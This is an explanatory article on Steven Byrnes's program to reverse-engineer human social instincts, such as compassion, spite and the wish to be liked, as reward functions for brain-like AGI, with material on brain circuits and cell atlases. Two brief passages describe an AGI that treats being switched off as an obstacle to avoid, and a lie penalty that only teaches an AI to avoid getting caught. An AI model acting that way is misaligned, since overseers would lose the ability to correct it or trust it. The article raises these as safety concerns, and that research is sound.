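# A research program for reverse-engineering human social instincts for AI

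## The question the program asks

Reverse-engineering human social instincts is a research program in AI safety. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, set it out in 2022. He wants to understand the inborn drives behind compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of fairness well enough that a programmer could write them as code. The code would go into a brain-like AGI, an artificial general intelligence that learns and plans by algorithms similar to the human brain's. Nobody has built one, and researchers disagree about whether AGI will take that form. Byrnes guesses that it will, and thinks some people should prepare for that possibility either way, because whoever builds such a machine will have to decide what counts as a reward for it.

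### Reward functions, in machines and in people

A reward function is the rule that tells a learning agent how good or bad its current situation is. The agent learns to act in ways that get more reward. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of a program that learns Othello by playing it. If the program gets +1 for each win and −1 for each loss, it gets better at winning as it trains. Swapping the two numbers, with no other change to the code, makes it get better at losing instead, which takes different skills.

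According to Byrnes, people also have a reward function, shaped by evolution. In it, pain is bad, eating when hungry is good, and there are dozens of other terms. He calls these terms innate drives, and the research literature also calls them "primary rewards". They differ from everyday goals such as getting out of debt, which a person develops through a long interplay between innate drives and everything they have learned about money.

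Social instincts are the innate drives and reactions that underlie compassion, friendship, spite, norm-following and the sense of fairness. Byrnes expects to find circuitry that, after years of learning, leads people to sometimes find helping someone motivating in itself. He doesn't expect a circuit for altruism as a dictionary defines it. He wants to know, among other things, how many such circuits there are and how they correspond to English words for emotions.

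### The Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem

Byrnes argues for the program in a series of fifteen posts, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. In the third post, *Two subsystems*, he divides the brain according to whether each region learns from scratch within a lifetime.

Byrnes claims that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, including the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. He calls this part the Learning Subsystem. Its adjustable settings start out random, so its early outputs are useless to the animal, but they improve as training signals change the settings. He calls the rest the Steering Subsystem. It consists mainly of the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain made of many tiny cell groups. Genes specify the Steering Subsystem's logic, which includes rules for shivering, vomiting and getting goosebumps. Byrnes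 compares it to what programmers call business logic, the part of a program that meets a specific practical requirement, such as attaching the right form to a Texas tax filing.

It also has the reward function, and that is where the "steering" comes in. A squirrel's cortex and a human's cortex run roughly similar learning algorithms, in this picture, and yet one animal learns to be good at squirrel things and the other at human things. Much of the difference lies in what the brainstem and hypothalamus reward. For squirrels that might include burying nuts in the fall; for humans, high social status. (Byrnes flags the example as oversimplified.)

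The two subsystems need separate sensory processing. A mouse runs away when a dark blob expands in the upper part of its visual field, because such a blob is often a bird. This reflex uses a visual processor in the brainstem that is much cruder than the visual cortex and connects directly to the circuit for running away. The reflex could not have evolved to use the visual cortex, because the cortex learns patterns from experience, and nothing fixes in advance which of its neurons will come to represent expanding dark blobs, or whether any will.

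Neither the division nor the dispute about it is new. Byrnes says the AI researchers Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George have given similar accounts. Adam Marblestone, writing in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, calls Byrnes's version a remarkable synthesis of the literature. Marblestone had proposed in 2016 that evolution equipped the brain with many specific training targets for different parts of the cortex. Byrnes acknowledges in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) that most evolutionary psychologists, who think the cortex itself has inborn modules, would probably reject learning from scratch. Cell-type atlases now supply some evidence on this question.

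Byrnes groups the drives behind friendship and justice with hunger. In the same post, he supports this with a thought experiment about MuZero, a game-playing program that learns from reward. If its reward were fixed at zero, it would produce random outputs forever and never start fighting for justice. This shows that kindness needs some source of reward, but not that the reward is social, since a child could in principle learn kindness purely as a means to food and comfort. To argue that the reward is social, Byrnes cites studies of rodents that found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that orchestrate parenting and sociability, and others that orchestrate aggression. He expects the same in humans.

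### Two questions, one of them neglected

If you touch a hot stove once, you will not do it again. How the burn changed your behavior is a question about learning. Why the brain treats burns as bad in the first place, and what else it treats as bad or good, are questions about the reward function.

Neuroscientists can study learning without knowing much about the reward function. They just need something rats like and something rats dislike, such as cheese and electric shocks. Byrnes's impression is that neuroscientists have written many thousands of papers about how the brain learns from reward and practically none that directly address what it rewards. He sees the same imbalance in computer science, where a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of AI that trains agents by reward) will devote a few paragraphs to what the reward should be and the rest to how to get more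 of it.

"Practically none" is an impression rather than a count, and its accuracy depends heavily on what "directly" means. The rodent studies of parenting and aggression are certainly about innate social behavior, but Byrnes sees a lack of work that treats such cell groups as terms in a reward function and examines what desires a learning cortex would develop if it trained on them for twenty years.

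Byrnes thinks the neglected question is the more important one for safety. In *My AGI safety research* (2024), a review of his year's work, he imagines future developers of a brain-like AGI whose source code has a slot labeled "reward function", which they don't know how to fill. While the system is weak, they can try something obvious, watch it misbehave, switch it off and try again. He expects this trial and error to fail catastrophically once the system is good enough at planning to treat being switched off as another obstacle to avoid. At that point, the developers would need a reward function that somebody had already thought through.

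If an AI's developers add a penalty for lying, the penalty can apply only when something detects the lie, so they have actually penalized getting caught.

Byrnes also doesn't expect good social drives to arise on their own. Developers will probably have to include something like curiosity, because agents without it learn poorly. But they could presumably reach general intelligence without social instincts such as compassion, since some high-functioning sociopaths understand the world and other people perfectly well yet seem to lack some of these instincts. A good upbringing would not supply them either, he argues in *Two paths forward*, the twelfth post of the series. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving human families, and some of these animals have torn off people's limbs.

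Byrnes wants neuroscientists to understand social instincts long before anyone understands the cortex well enough to copy it, because he fears a machine that combines a copied cortex with an ill-chosen reward function. He estimates that the cortex currently gets orders of magnitude more research effort than social instincts do.

### What an answer would look like

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes asks for "legible pseudocode" as the program's end product, meaning an algorithm in readable, code-like steps. The algorithm has to fit how people behave, including everyday experience, make evolutionary sense, and come with an account of how actual neurons carry it out. *Symbol grounding and human social instincts*, the thirteenth post of the series, adds that success in a perfect world would mean hypotheses that name particular cell groups, along with experiments that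 trace those cells' connections, or switch the cells on and off, and get the predicted results.

Hunger shows that the format is reasonable. As Byrnes reads the evidence, one population of neurons in the hypothalamus seems to run a rule that is already close to pseudocode: if the body is under-nourished, produce a feeling of hunger, start rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reduce fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain.

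A social rule is easy to write in the same format. Byrnes gives a deliberately crude one for envy: if I am not happy, and I become aware that someone else is happy, issue a negative reward. (He has since come to doubt that envy is a social instinct at all.) But while under-nourishment is a state of one's own body, "someone else is happy" is a thought about another mind, and no sense organ signals it.

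### The symbol grounding problem

Suppose Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you're cute. You immediately feel something, and you might have felt something quite different if it had been Fang instead of Xiu. On Byrnes's account, your cortex learned everything you know about Jun, Xiu, Fang and cuteness from scratch, and it stores this knowledge as an enormous set of unlabeled entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". Yet one particular state of the cortex has to trigger a fixed circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem, and a nearly identical state has to trigger a different reaction. Byrnes uses the term "symbol grounding problem" for the question of how fixed innate circuits can respond to learned, unlabeled concepts.

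Two quick answers fail. The genes can't wire the Xiu neurons straight to the circuit, because there were no Xiu neurons until you met Xiu. Specialization among cortical regions helps a little, since it probably separates patterns about sounds from patterns about sights, but the Xiu thought and the Fang thought are made of the same kinds of material. A learning algorithm can't find the connection on its own either, because it would need a signal for when the connection is right, and whatever produces that signal would already have to detect that Xiu likes you.

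Byrnes admits a third possible answer, which is that the problem has no solution and his picture of a cortex that learns from scratch is therefore wrong. He doesn't believe it, partly because easier versions of the problem, such as imprinting in geese, look solvable. Goslings follow whatever suitable object they see 13 to 16 hours after hatching, usually their mother but occasionally a boot or a box. In his sketch of how this could work, a crude detector in the brainstem fires during those hours at anything vaguely mother-like, and each firing trains a small learned circuit to respond to whatever the gosling is seeing at the time. The training then stops permanently. The gosling now has a detector for its own mother, and because the genes laid down the detector's output line, other innate circuits can use it. Byrnes calls the sketch plausible but says he has not read the imprinting literature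 closely enough to know whether it is right.

The goose's case is easier to explain, though, because a crude detector can roughly recognize a mother by her appearance. Xiu's opinion of you can't be seen, and Xiu may not even be in the room. Any proposal about human social instincts has to explain how a brainstem can respond to something like that.

### The program from 2022 to 2026

Byrnes announced the end of the original series in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished* (2022). The series was about as long as a 300-page book, and its last post listed seven open problems, rated by how enthusiastic he was about each. Reverse-engineering human social instincts received five out of five stars. A companion project, checking whether Byrnes is, in his words, "full of crap" about neuroscience, received three. The rest depends on that project, because he would throw out the whole series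 if his picture of the brain were wrong.

For a while he had no worked example of a social instinct. In late 2023 he chose one to study, the drive to feel liked and admired, and spent much of 2024 working out how the brain might implement it. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes a circuit for this drive. It is now also a 26-page preprint, whose third version appeared in May 2026. In his review of 2025, he writes that after proposing the circuit he sensed diminishing returns in neuroscience. He then turned to applying what he had learned to alignment, the problem of giving an AI the motivations its designers intend.

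The January 2026 revision of the series shows the shift. It includes an eighth open problem, "reward function design", which is the computer-science counterpart to the work on instincts. The problem is rated four stars, or five where the work aims directly at alignment. Byrnes thinks the field has a handful of interesting ideas so far, such as curiosity drives, but lacks even the vocabulary to describe how human social instincts work. The problem of social instincts kept its five-star rating, which three other problems on the list also have.

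The five-star rating indicates priority. Byrnes calls an understanding of social instincts probably useful for AI safety, and in *Social drives 1* (2025) he says only that it "might" yield tools for alignment. He does not present it as a finished plan. He doubts that anyone will recover the human circuits completely, and hopes for something like the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of social behavior. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he writes that he does not want developers to copy the full set of human social drives, since it includes bloodlust and teenage angst.

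Getting from a proposed circuit to tested pseudocode takes four kinds of work. Cell-type atlases list the parts, which is necessary because the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of tiny cell groups, most of them still unmeasured. Wiring diagrams show which cells connect to which, and so whether a proposed circuit could exist. Models of reward express a drive as an equation with measurable quantities. Tests in artificial agents show what a learner comes to do when it trains on such a drive. All this work would have to confirm or correct Byrnes's hypothesized circuit for compassion, spite and the wish to be liked. A loneliness circuit in mice, which experimenters have mapped cell group by cell group, is a fair example of what confirmation looks like for a single drive. Applying the results to the reward function of an AGI is a further step, which Byrnes has only recently begun.

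## A proposed circuit for compassion, spite and the wish to be liked

In *A Theory of Laughter* (2023), Byrnes looks for an evolutionary reason to laugh, writes a short rule that would serve that purpose, checks it against everyday life, and then searches the literature for neurons that might carry it out. A year later he used the same method on compassion, spite and the wish to be liked, which need much more complex circuitry.

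### Laughter, the simpler case

Young animals play-fight, and the practice presumably makes them better at real fights. But a play-fight that escalates is dangerous for both animals, so both benefit from signaling that they are only playing. Dogs do this with a bow and rats with an ultrasonic chirp. Byrnes accepts an old theory that laughter is the human version. His rule for producing it, in paraphrase, is:

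```
IF   signals of high stakes are active
AND  signals of low stakes are active too, and stronger
THEN laugh, and feel safer and more energetic
```

These are innate signals in the hypothalamus and brainstem, perhaps some of the same ones that speed up and slow down the heart. They can differ from what a person believes, which is why people's hearts race at scary movies.

Tickling fits the rule well. Fingers near your neck set off a startle reaction, and knowing that they belong to a friend signals that you're safe. Your own fingers don't tickle you for the same reason that your own voice doesn't startle you. Jokes have to produce both signals with words alone. Byrnes thinks they do this by switching the listener between a tense and a safe reading of a situation within the second or two that arousal takes to fade.

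Some commenters preferred the theory that clashing interpretations are funny in themselves. Byrnes replied that remarking that someone's bag of candy is rectangular changes the frame, but nobody laughs. Another commenter offered a counterexample to his own theory. If you step into the street without looking and a car screeches to a halt in time, you feel arousal and then relief, but it isn't funny. Byrnes answered that a person who was nearly run over stays on edge for minutes, so the feeling of safety comes too late to overlap with the fright. He may be right, but nobody has measured either signal, and he concedes that readers could fairly accuse him of special pleading.

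Byrnes once removed a third condition from the rule, which required evidence of a social situation. An autistic test reader had found the condition puzzling, and Byrnes later concluded that this kind of evidence is especially likely to be missing in autistic people, so the rule implied that they never laugh.

Byrnes hasn't found the neurons. The literature suggests a cell group in the hypothalamus called the parvafox nucleus, and destroying it cut rodents' laughter more than tenfold. But the damage may have spread to neighboring cells, and other experiments link the parvafox cells to defense. He would start instead from a midbrain area that experimenters have already tied to laughter, trace its inputs, and study the cell groups they come from.

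### Detecting another person

The laughter rule uses only signals about one's own situation, but compassion requires a signal about someone else's. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes builds that signal from four ingredients. The first is a set of crude brainstem detectors, like the one that makes a mouse run from an expanding dark blob.

In people, one such detector responds to skittering spiders, but it also responds to centipedes and misses an odd-looking spider that keeps still. Byrnes argues that nearly all animals have similar detectors for conspecifics (members of their own species), because nearly all animals treat them in special ways when mating, fighting, huddling or raising young. In people, the triggers would include faces, voices, touch and a human gait.

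He proposes that all these detectors trigger a single reaction. He used to call it the "thinking of a conspecific" flag, but renamed it the "social attention reflex" in the May 2026 revision.

### Short-term predictors

A spider detector doesn't explain why you tense up when someone tells you there is a spider behind you. Byrnes explains that with a short-term predictor, a small learned circuit of the same kind as the gosling's mother detector. It takes input from the cortex and also receives a supervisory signal, which carries what the innate reaction actually did. The predictor adjusts its connections to shrink the error:

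error = actual reaction − predicted reaction

After repeated encounters with spiders, the word "spider" is enough to produce the output, and the output can set off the reaction by itself. Similarly, thinking about a friend who lives in another city can trigger the social attention reflex.

This arrangement keeps your friend's welfare important to you while she is away. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes imagines a brain that penalizes only the sight of a spider. A person with this brain could feel better by closing their eyes, and would soon learn that unseen spiders bring no penalty. If a predictor feeds into the reward function, an unseen spider still produces real penalties. So a person can get reward or punishment just by thinking, for instance when they realize an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment.

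### Controlling what the predictors learn

A predictor learns from whatever the cortex is representing at the time. If you were daydreaming about a singer when a spider ran past, you could end up afraid of the singer. Byrnes thinks involuntary attention prevents this. The spider detector turns your eyes to the spider and forces your thoughts onto it just before the predictor updates.

A commenter doubted that attention is this selective. If a spider lands on an old exercise bike in your basement, you will be looking straight at the bike, but people don't come to fear exercise bikes. Byrnes thinks you do learn a slight fear of the bike, the basement and even the lighting. It is too weak to notice and fades as other bikes turn out to be harmless, but you would notice it if you saw five spiders on five bikes over a few months.

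The Steering Subsystem can also control when a predictor learns. Suppose a predictor for anger takes its input only from the cortex's model of how one's own body feels, and learns only while one is paying attention to those feelings. It will then find whichever unlabeled pattern in the cortex goes with actual anger. Byrnes calls this an "interoceptive concept finder" (interoception is the sense of one's own bodily state). He compares it to a linear probe, a simple classifier that AI researchers train on a neural network's internals to find where the network represents something.

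Learning has to stop at other times because the match no longer holds. Someone reading about an enraged hero has the concept of rage active in their cortex, but their own body is mildly angry at most. If the predictor kept learning from such moments, it would gradually stop predicting anger from the concept.

### Reading out another person's feelings

Byrnes proposes that when the social attention reflex fires, attention to one's own bodily feelings drops for a fraction of a second. The cortex's models of feelings can then settle into whatever fits the rest of its current thought, which is about the other person.

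Suppose that person is Zoe, and she is smiling. You learned from your own experience that smiling goes with pleasure, so her smile weakly activates your concept of pleasure. That concept activates the predictor that learned to recognize your own pleasure. A gate lets the predictor's output through only while the reflex is active. The hypothalamus then receives a signal, through a genetically specified connection, that Zoe seems pleased. Because learning is off, the predictor doesn't correct itself even though you feel little pleasure yourself.

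This is Byrnes's answer to the symbol grounding problem. He now calls his earlier attempt, *Spatial attention as a "tell" for empathetic simulation?* (2024), wrong. That post treated the location of one's attention in space as the clue that a feeling belonged to someone else.

Byrnes calls the readout a "transient empathetic simulation", though he warns that even this term may be too grand for a learned association between a sight and a feeling. The simulation doesn't require taking Zoe's point of view. In this theory, social instincts can respond directly only to what someone seems to feel. If you imagine that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the hypothalamus can't use that, because it has no innate signal for saxophones. This limit could count against the theory, but Byrnes thinks it matches everyday experience.

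One commenter objected that "she's happy" may overlap with the sentence "I'm happy" without overlapping much with the experience of happiness. The commenter added that if the overlap were strong, people could cheer themselves up by pretending that their friends were happy. Byrnes replied that people can't choose what they believe. A person at a desk in Boston, for example, can't decide to believe they are scuba diving. But the commenter's worry was that wishing Sally were happy might set off the same signal as believing it. Byrnes declined to give his full reasons on that point because they involve details of brain algorithms that he doesn't want to publish, so readers can't check them.

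### The compassion / spite circuit

The circuit needs two more quantities. One is an innate parameter that runs from friend to enemy. The other is the momentary jump in physiological arousal when you notice someone, which tracks how much seems to be at stake. Your neighbor and your boss may both be friends, but you react more strongly to your boss's mood.

Byrnes draws the circuit as a series of diagrams. The pseudocode below is a paraphrase of them, and the single multiplication is a simplification:

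```
IF the social attention reflex is active:
    stop attending to my own bodily feelings
    feeling = output of my pleasure predictor, learning switched off
              (positive for pleasure, negative for displeasure)
    side    = +1 if the person registers as a friend, -1 if as an enemy
    stakes  = my jump in arousal on noticing the person
    reward  = side * stakes * feeling
```

A friend's pleasure is rewarding and a friend's pain is unpleasant, which produces compassion. For an enemy, these reactions reverse, which produces spite and schadenfreude. Byrnes leaves open how the brain decides who is a friend. He guesses that many circuits contribute, and that one of them makes the brain more likely to classify people as friends when they bring good things, even nonsocial ones such as food.

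The pseudocode does not check whether the other person is thinking about you. Byrnes had expected to need an extra ingredient for that, since the wish to be liked concerns how people feel about you in particular. In his solution, the detectors fire hardest when somebody turns to face you, makes eye contact or calls out to you, and at those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about you. A large share of the circuit's rewards therefore comes from people's feelings about you.

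In *Social drives 1* he sorts the occasions on which the circuit fires into four groups:

| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: you want them happy | Approval Reward: you want them pleased with you |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

Suppose you spend an hour fixing your friend Ana's bicycle. She tries the brakes, then looks you in the eye and smiles. Her gaze triggers an eye-contact detector in your brainstem, which sets off the social attention reflex and a jump in arousal. For an instant you stop noticing your sore knees. Her smile activates your concept of pleasure, the predictor fires, and the gate is open. Ana registers as a friend, so you get a positive reward, which the arousal scales up. Learning attaches the reward to whatever you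 were thinking just beforehand, roughly that Ana is happy with you for fixing her bike. The next time she needs a repair, the thought of her thanks is already a little rewarding.

If you had instead overheard Ana in the next room telling her brother how well the bike runs, her voice would have set off the same circuit, but more weakly. You would have learned to like Ana being happy whether or not she was thinking of you, which is called Sympathy Reward. If you and Ana hated each other, her smile would have felt unpleasant and a scowl would have been satisfying.

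Byrnes sketches a second circuit on the same plan. It reads out another person's fear or submission instead of their pleasure and rewards you for causing it, which would explain why some people seek dominance. As drawn, it could wrongly reward you for seeing a friend give in to a bully who is also threatening you, so he suggests shutting it off whenever you are afraid yourself. He expects many more such circuits, including ones for play, love, lust and loneliness.

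### What Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward do to people

Sympathy Reward leads people to help their friends. It also makes a friend's suffering unpleasant to think about. People can escape that feeling by looking away, by deciding that the friend is fine, or by coming to see the friend as unimportant, as an enemy or as not quite a person. Byrnes finds this avoidance less puzzling than the fact that people ever keep paying attention to a suffering friend. Part of his answer is that being visibly compassionate earns approval. He also thinks that Sympathy Reward alone would give people some motive to slip a harmless antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, but that Approval Reward usually outweighs that motive.

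*Social drives 2* (2025) attributes a wider range of behavior to Approval Reward. People seek credit, avoid blame and want prestige. They also follow norms, though mostly those of people they consider important. For example, 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. Because thoughts alone can trigger the reward, people also get a little of it whenever they imagine how good they look to others. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if some people did this 10,000 times a day, though the number is a guess. He thinks the resulting feeling is sometimes what we call pride.

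He originally thought that you want someone's approval to the extent that you like and admire them. He now thinks it depends on how high-stakes the interaction feels, because people react strongly to praise from a boss they only mildly like. In June 2026 he added a note to *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, the post that gives the older account, saying that very little of the post still seems worth reading.

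Readers have raised cases that don't fit the four-way table. You can feel envy when a friend wins an award, compassion for a wounded enemy soldier, or guilt over something nobody will ever discover. Byrnes attributes envy to frustrated craving. He thinks the friend/enemy parameter can flip within a second or two as attention moves from one aspect of a person to another, so the soldier can register as a friend while you attend to his pain. As for secret guilt, a person can be certain that nobody will find out and still react viscerally to the possibility, much as they might feel nervous sitting on a sealed box containing a giant spider.

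Another reader pointed out, in the discussion of *Social drives 2*, that Approval Reward can't get norm enforcement started, because punishing a liar makes you look honest only if people already understand punishment as a sign of valuing honesty. Byrnes proposed two steps in reply. First, people get angry at each other over ordinary conflicts, such as two sisters wanting different dinners, and everyone learns that anger at a behavior signals dislike of it. Then people can use anger to impress those whose approval they want. He admits that he hasn't worked out the mechanism that makes the sisters enemies.

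The proposal relies on arousal to explain much of the difference between people. Someone who barely reacts to a distant voice but reliably reacts to eye contact would get most of their social reward from attention, and would grow up wanting admiration more than they want others to be well. Byrnes suggests that many autistic people have the opposite pattern, reacting to someone at the edge of their vision but finding eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it. His simple theory of sociopathy is that low arousal in general weakens both motives. He also speculates that an unusually strong reaction to being noticed leads to narcissistic personality disorder, or to autism if it is so strong that the person avoids attention.

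These stories are flexible enough to fit almost anyone after the fact, but Byrnes draws one testable prediction from them. Extraverts and thrill-seekers, who tend to have low arousal, should care more about status relative to compassion than other people do. He hasn't tested this and doesn't consider it a strong prediction.

### Where the parts might be

Byrnes writes that he becomes less confident as the argument proceeds. The ratings below apply to what each part of the circuit does, and he is much less sure where each part is located.

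| Part | Proposed location | Byrnes's confidence in the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors of other people | Superior colliculus for sight and inferior colliculus for sound, both in the brainstem | "Rock-solid" |
| Social attention reflex | Perhaps the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus | "Rock-solid" |
| Short-term predictors | Mostly small clusters in the amygdala, lateral septum or nucleus accumbens | "Rock-solid" |
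| Control of attention and learning rate | Several pathways, probably including ones that use acetylcholine | Feels "pretty good" |
| Readout of another's feelings | Perhaps the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex | Feels "pretty good", though the idea is newer |
| Friend/enemy parameter | Two cell groups that inhibit each other, probably in the hypothalamus | Speculative |
| Arousal as a multiplier | Locus coeruleus, a brainstem group of about 30,000 neurons | Speculative |

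"Rock-solid" seems too strong a description of the social attention reflex. Animals can almost certainly detect their own species, but the rest of the circuit depends on the much more specific claim that all the detectors trigger the same reaction, and that this reaction also turns attention away from the body.

To look for the reflex, Byrnes proposes that experimenters first find one of the detectors, such as the one for faces, then trace where its cells send their output and study each target. If he is right, one target should also receive input from the detectors for voice and touch, and activating it should briefly reduce attention to bodily feelings. The first step still needs work, because he isn't certain that the visual detectors are in the superior colliculus, and he distrusts the methods of some papers on the subject.

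Experiments on rats offer some indirect support. Márquez and colleagues (2015) found that rats choose the arm of a T-shaped maze that benefits another rat, and Bartal and colleagues (2014) found that rats free a trapped companion only if they feel friendly toward it. The second result closely resembles what a friend/enemy parameter would produce. But Byrnes points out in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that neither result requires a readout of the other rat's feelings, since rats might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. He also found no evidence either way on whether rats go out of their way to harm rats they hate, so they may have only the compassionate half of the circuit.

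### Rival accounts of where social motives come from

Many psychologists attribute more social knowledge to the genes than Byrnes does. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a "norm system", a set of psychological mechanisms for learning a group's rules, following them and punishing people who don't. On this view, the evidence suggests that much of the machinery is specific to norms. Byrnes explains the same behavior with Approval Reward and ordinary learning. He objects to richer innate machinery because of the symbol grounding problem, which applies to "norm" and "honesty" as much as to Xiu.

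A commenter suggested a more modest version, in which the brain innately reads facial expressions, including ones too brief to notice. Byrnes replied that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. He added that people quickly become aware of the things that trigger innate reactions, such as a poke or a foul smell, whereas most people never notice these brief expressions. The point about blind people is a good argument against an innate reading of faces, but it doesn't rule out an innate reading of tone of voice, which would be the human equivalent of the happy squeak.

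Other accounts give learning a larger role. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have functioned as reward and punishment since early in human history, and that norms spread this way. Byrnes could agree with all of that, but he wants to know why approval is rewarding, which the paper takes for granted.

Someone might answer that children learn to value approval because it gets them things. In *Symbol grounding and human social instincts*, Byrnes gives several reasons to doubt this:

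- Children crave admiration very early, and in situations where it brings them no obvious benefit.
- He would be more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for his career.
- The craving seems to exist in every culture, yet its strength varies a lot between people, and some psychopaths appear to lack it. Sensitivity to pain varies like that too. Useful learned habits tend not to, since nearly everybody scratches an itch with their fingernails.

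The Tom Hanks example is weak evidence, because a person could have learned that approval from famous people is usually useful and then applied that lesson too broadly. Variation between people is better evidence, but only if it is largely genetic. Byrnes believes it is, based on research into the heritability of personality.

*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* offers a third possibility, that kindness is a by-product of understanding people. On this view, we constantly simulate others to get along with them, and simulating them is enough to make doing what they want feel somewhat good. Kindness would then need no special circuit. Byrnes objects that a desire lasts only as long as it predicts actual reward. If helping Ana felt good merely because her happiness resembles yours, your brain would learn to tell the two apart and the feeling would fade. That is why his own circuit has a gate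 and a way to switch off learning. His objection depends on how finely the brain learns such distinctions, which nobody has measured for social feelings.

Switching cells off could help distinguish these accounts. If Byrnes is right, silencing a particular small group of cells in an adult animal's hypothalamus or brainstem would stop it from caring how its companions feel, whatever cues it had learned to read, but leave its hunger normal. If the motive is learned or a by-product of simulation, no such group should exist. If social concepts are innate, parts of the cortex should respond to specific social events before the animal could have learned about them, and Byrnes would have to give up his claim that the cortex learns from scratch. Rodent studies of aggression don't settle the matter. The Transmitter's *Newly found hypothalamus circuits shape bullying behaviors in mice* notes that activating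 certain neurons in the hypothalamus puts male mice into attack mode, but an attack is a fixed behavior, and the proposed circuit is supposed to produce flexible desires.

Byrnes doubts that psychology experiments on people can do much to test the theory. When a reader proposed measuring facial muscles while volunteers switched between admiring and condemning the same person, he answered that he could easily explain either outcome. He acknowledges the risk of inventing explanations after the fact, but says he rarely has two plausible hypotheses to test against each other, because it is hard enough to find one that fits everything he knows. The theory therefore depends on evidence from the cells themselves, and as far as he knows, nobody has yet found the two groups of cells he posits for friend and enemy.

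## Cell-type atlases of the hypothalamus

An experimenter looking for the two groups of cells that Byrnes proposes for friend and enemy first needs to know which groups exist. A cell-type atlas sorts the cells of a brain region by which genes they use, and usually records where each type lies. Neuroscientists now have nearly complete atlases of the mouse brain and a first detailed atlas of the human hypothalamus.

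### How to make an atlas

Nearly all of an animal's cells carry the same genes, but each cell uses only some of them. A cell that uses a gene makes RNA copies of it, so the RNA in a cell reveals which genes are in use. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, applied this to the whole mouse brain in four steps:

1. They sliced the brains of 317 mice, cut out the regions, loosened the tissue with an enzyme and pushed it through finer and finer pipettes until single cells floated free.
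2. They sequenced the RNA of about 7 million cells, one cell at a time, and kept the 4.0 million that passed quality checks.
3. Software grouped cells with similar gene use, then split each group again and again. It ended with 5,322 clusters, which the team arranged into 338 subclasses and 34 classes.
4. Pulling the tissue apart had destroyed the record of where each cell came from. The team therefore took thin sections of another mouse brain, used fluorescent probes to read 500 telltale genes in place, and assigned each of about 4.3 million cells to the cluster it matched best.

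As a check, a program predicted the hidden labels of some cells from their gene expression. It typically got the cluster right 87% of the time and the subclass 98%.

Separating tissue into single cells damages some cells more than others, especially large neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain. Other teams sequence only the cell's nucleus, which also works on frozen tissue, including human brains from brain banks.

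### The main atlases

Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, used nuclei from 55 mice. They kept splitting groups of nuclei as long as at least three marker genes distinguished the halves, and arrived at 4,998 clusters. Yao and colleagues' total was similar, but they used a different rule for when to stop splitting, so the two lists of clusters may not match.

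Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain*, imaged more than 1,100 genes in place. Their map is the best of the three for location, but its labels come from Yao and colleagues' clusters, so it isn't a third independent count of cell types.

*HypoMap* (Steuernagel, Lam and colleagues, 2022) is a unified mouse atlas that covers only the hypothalamus. Several of the same researchers then worked on the human counterpart, *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* (Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues, 2025), which combines new tissue from eight donors with published data from three more.

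| Atlas | Region | Cells or nuclei | Types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Whole mouse brain | 4.0 million cells | 5,322 |
| Langlieb and colleagues | Whole mouse brain | 4.4 million nuclei | 4,998 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Whole mouse brain | About 10 million cells, imaged in place | Yao and colleagues' labels |
| Steuernagel and colleagues | Mouse hypothalamus | 219,030 neurons | 320 types of neuron |
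| Tadross and colleagues | Human hypothalamus | 433,369 nuclei, of which 166,475 from neurons | 452, of which 413 are neurons |

(The mouse hypothalamus figures are the ones Tadross and colleagues used in comparing the two species.)

Newer work mostly covers narrower or neighboring regions. *A spatial and projection-based transcriptomic atlas of paraventricular hypothalamic cell types* covers one hypothalamic nucleus in detail. In 2026, *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* compared humans, macaques, marmosets and mice, but the basal ganglia include the striatum, which Byrnes assigns to the Learning Subsystem. Coverage of the monkey hypothalamus can be thin. For example, *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* sampled only small portions of the hypothalamus and brainstem.

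### The argument from cell diversity

In an Asterisk essay, Marblestone uses the 2023 data to support Byrnes's division of the brain. A region that learns from scratch needs only a generic scaffold and a learning algorithm to fill in the details, while a region whose logic comes from the genes has to contain a lot of specific information about what its species should seek and avoid. If Byrnes is right, distinct cell types should be concentrated in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and Marblestone points out that they are. Langlieb and colleagues found the greatest diversity in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus and the two main parts of the hindbrain.

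Yao and colleagues identified 5,322 clusters, about 3,900 of them in the groupings that cover the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain, though these groupings also include parts of the amygdala and cerebellum. The excitatory neurons of the cortex, hippocampus and olfactory areas make up only 517 clusters, in a volume 4 to 15 times that of any other major brain structure. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) proposes more generally, in Byrnes's terms, that evolution enlarges the learning subsystem by repeating the same modules, and the steering subsystem by adding new, specialized cell types.

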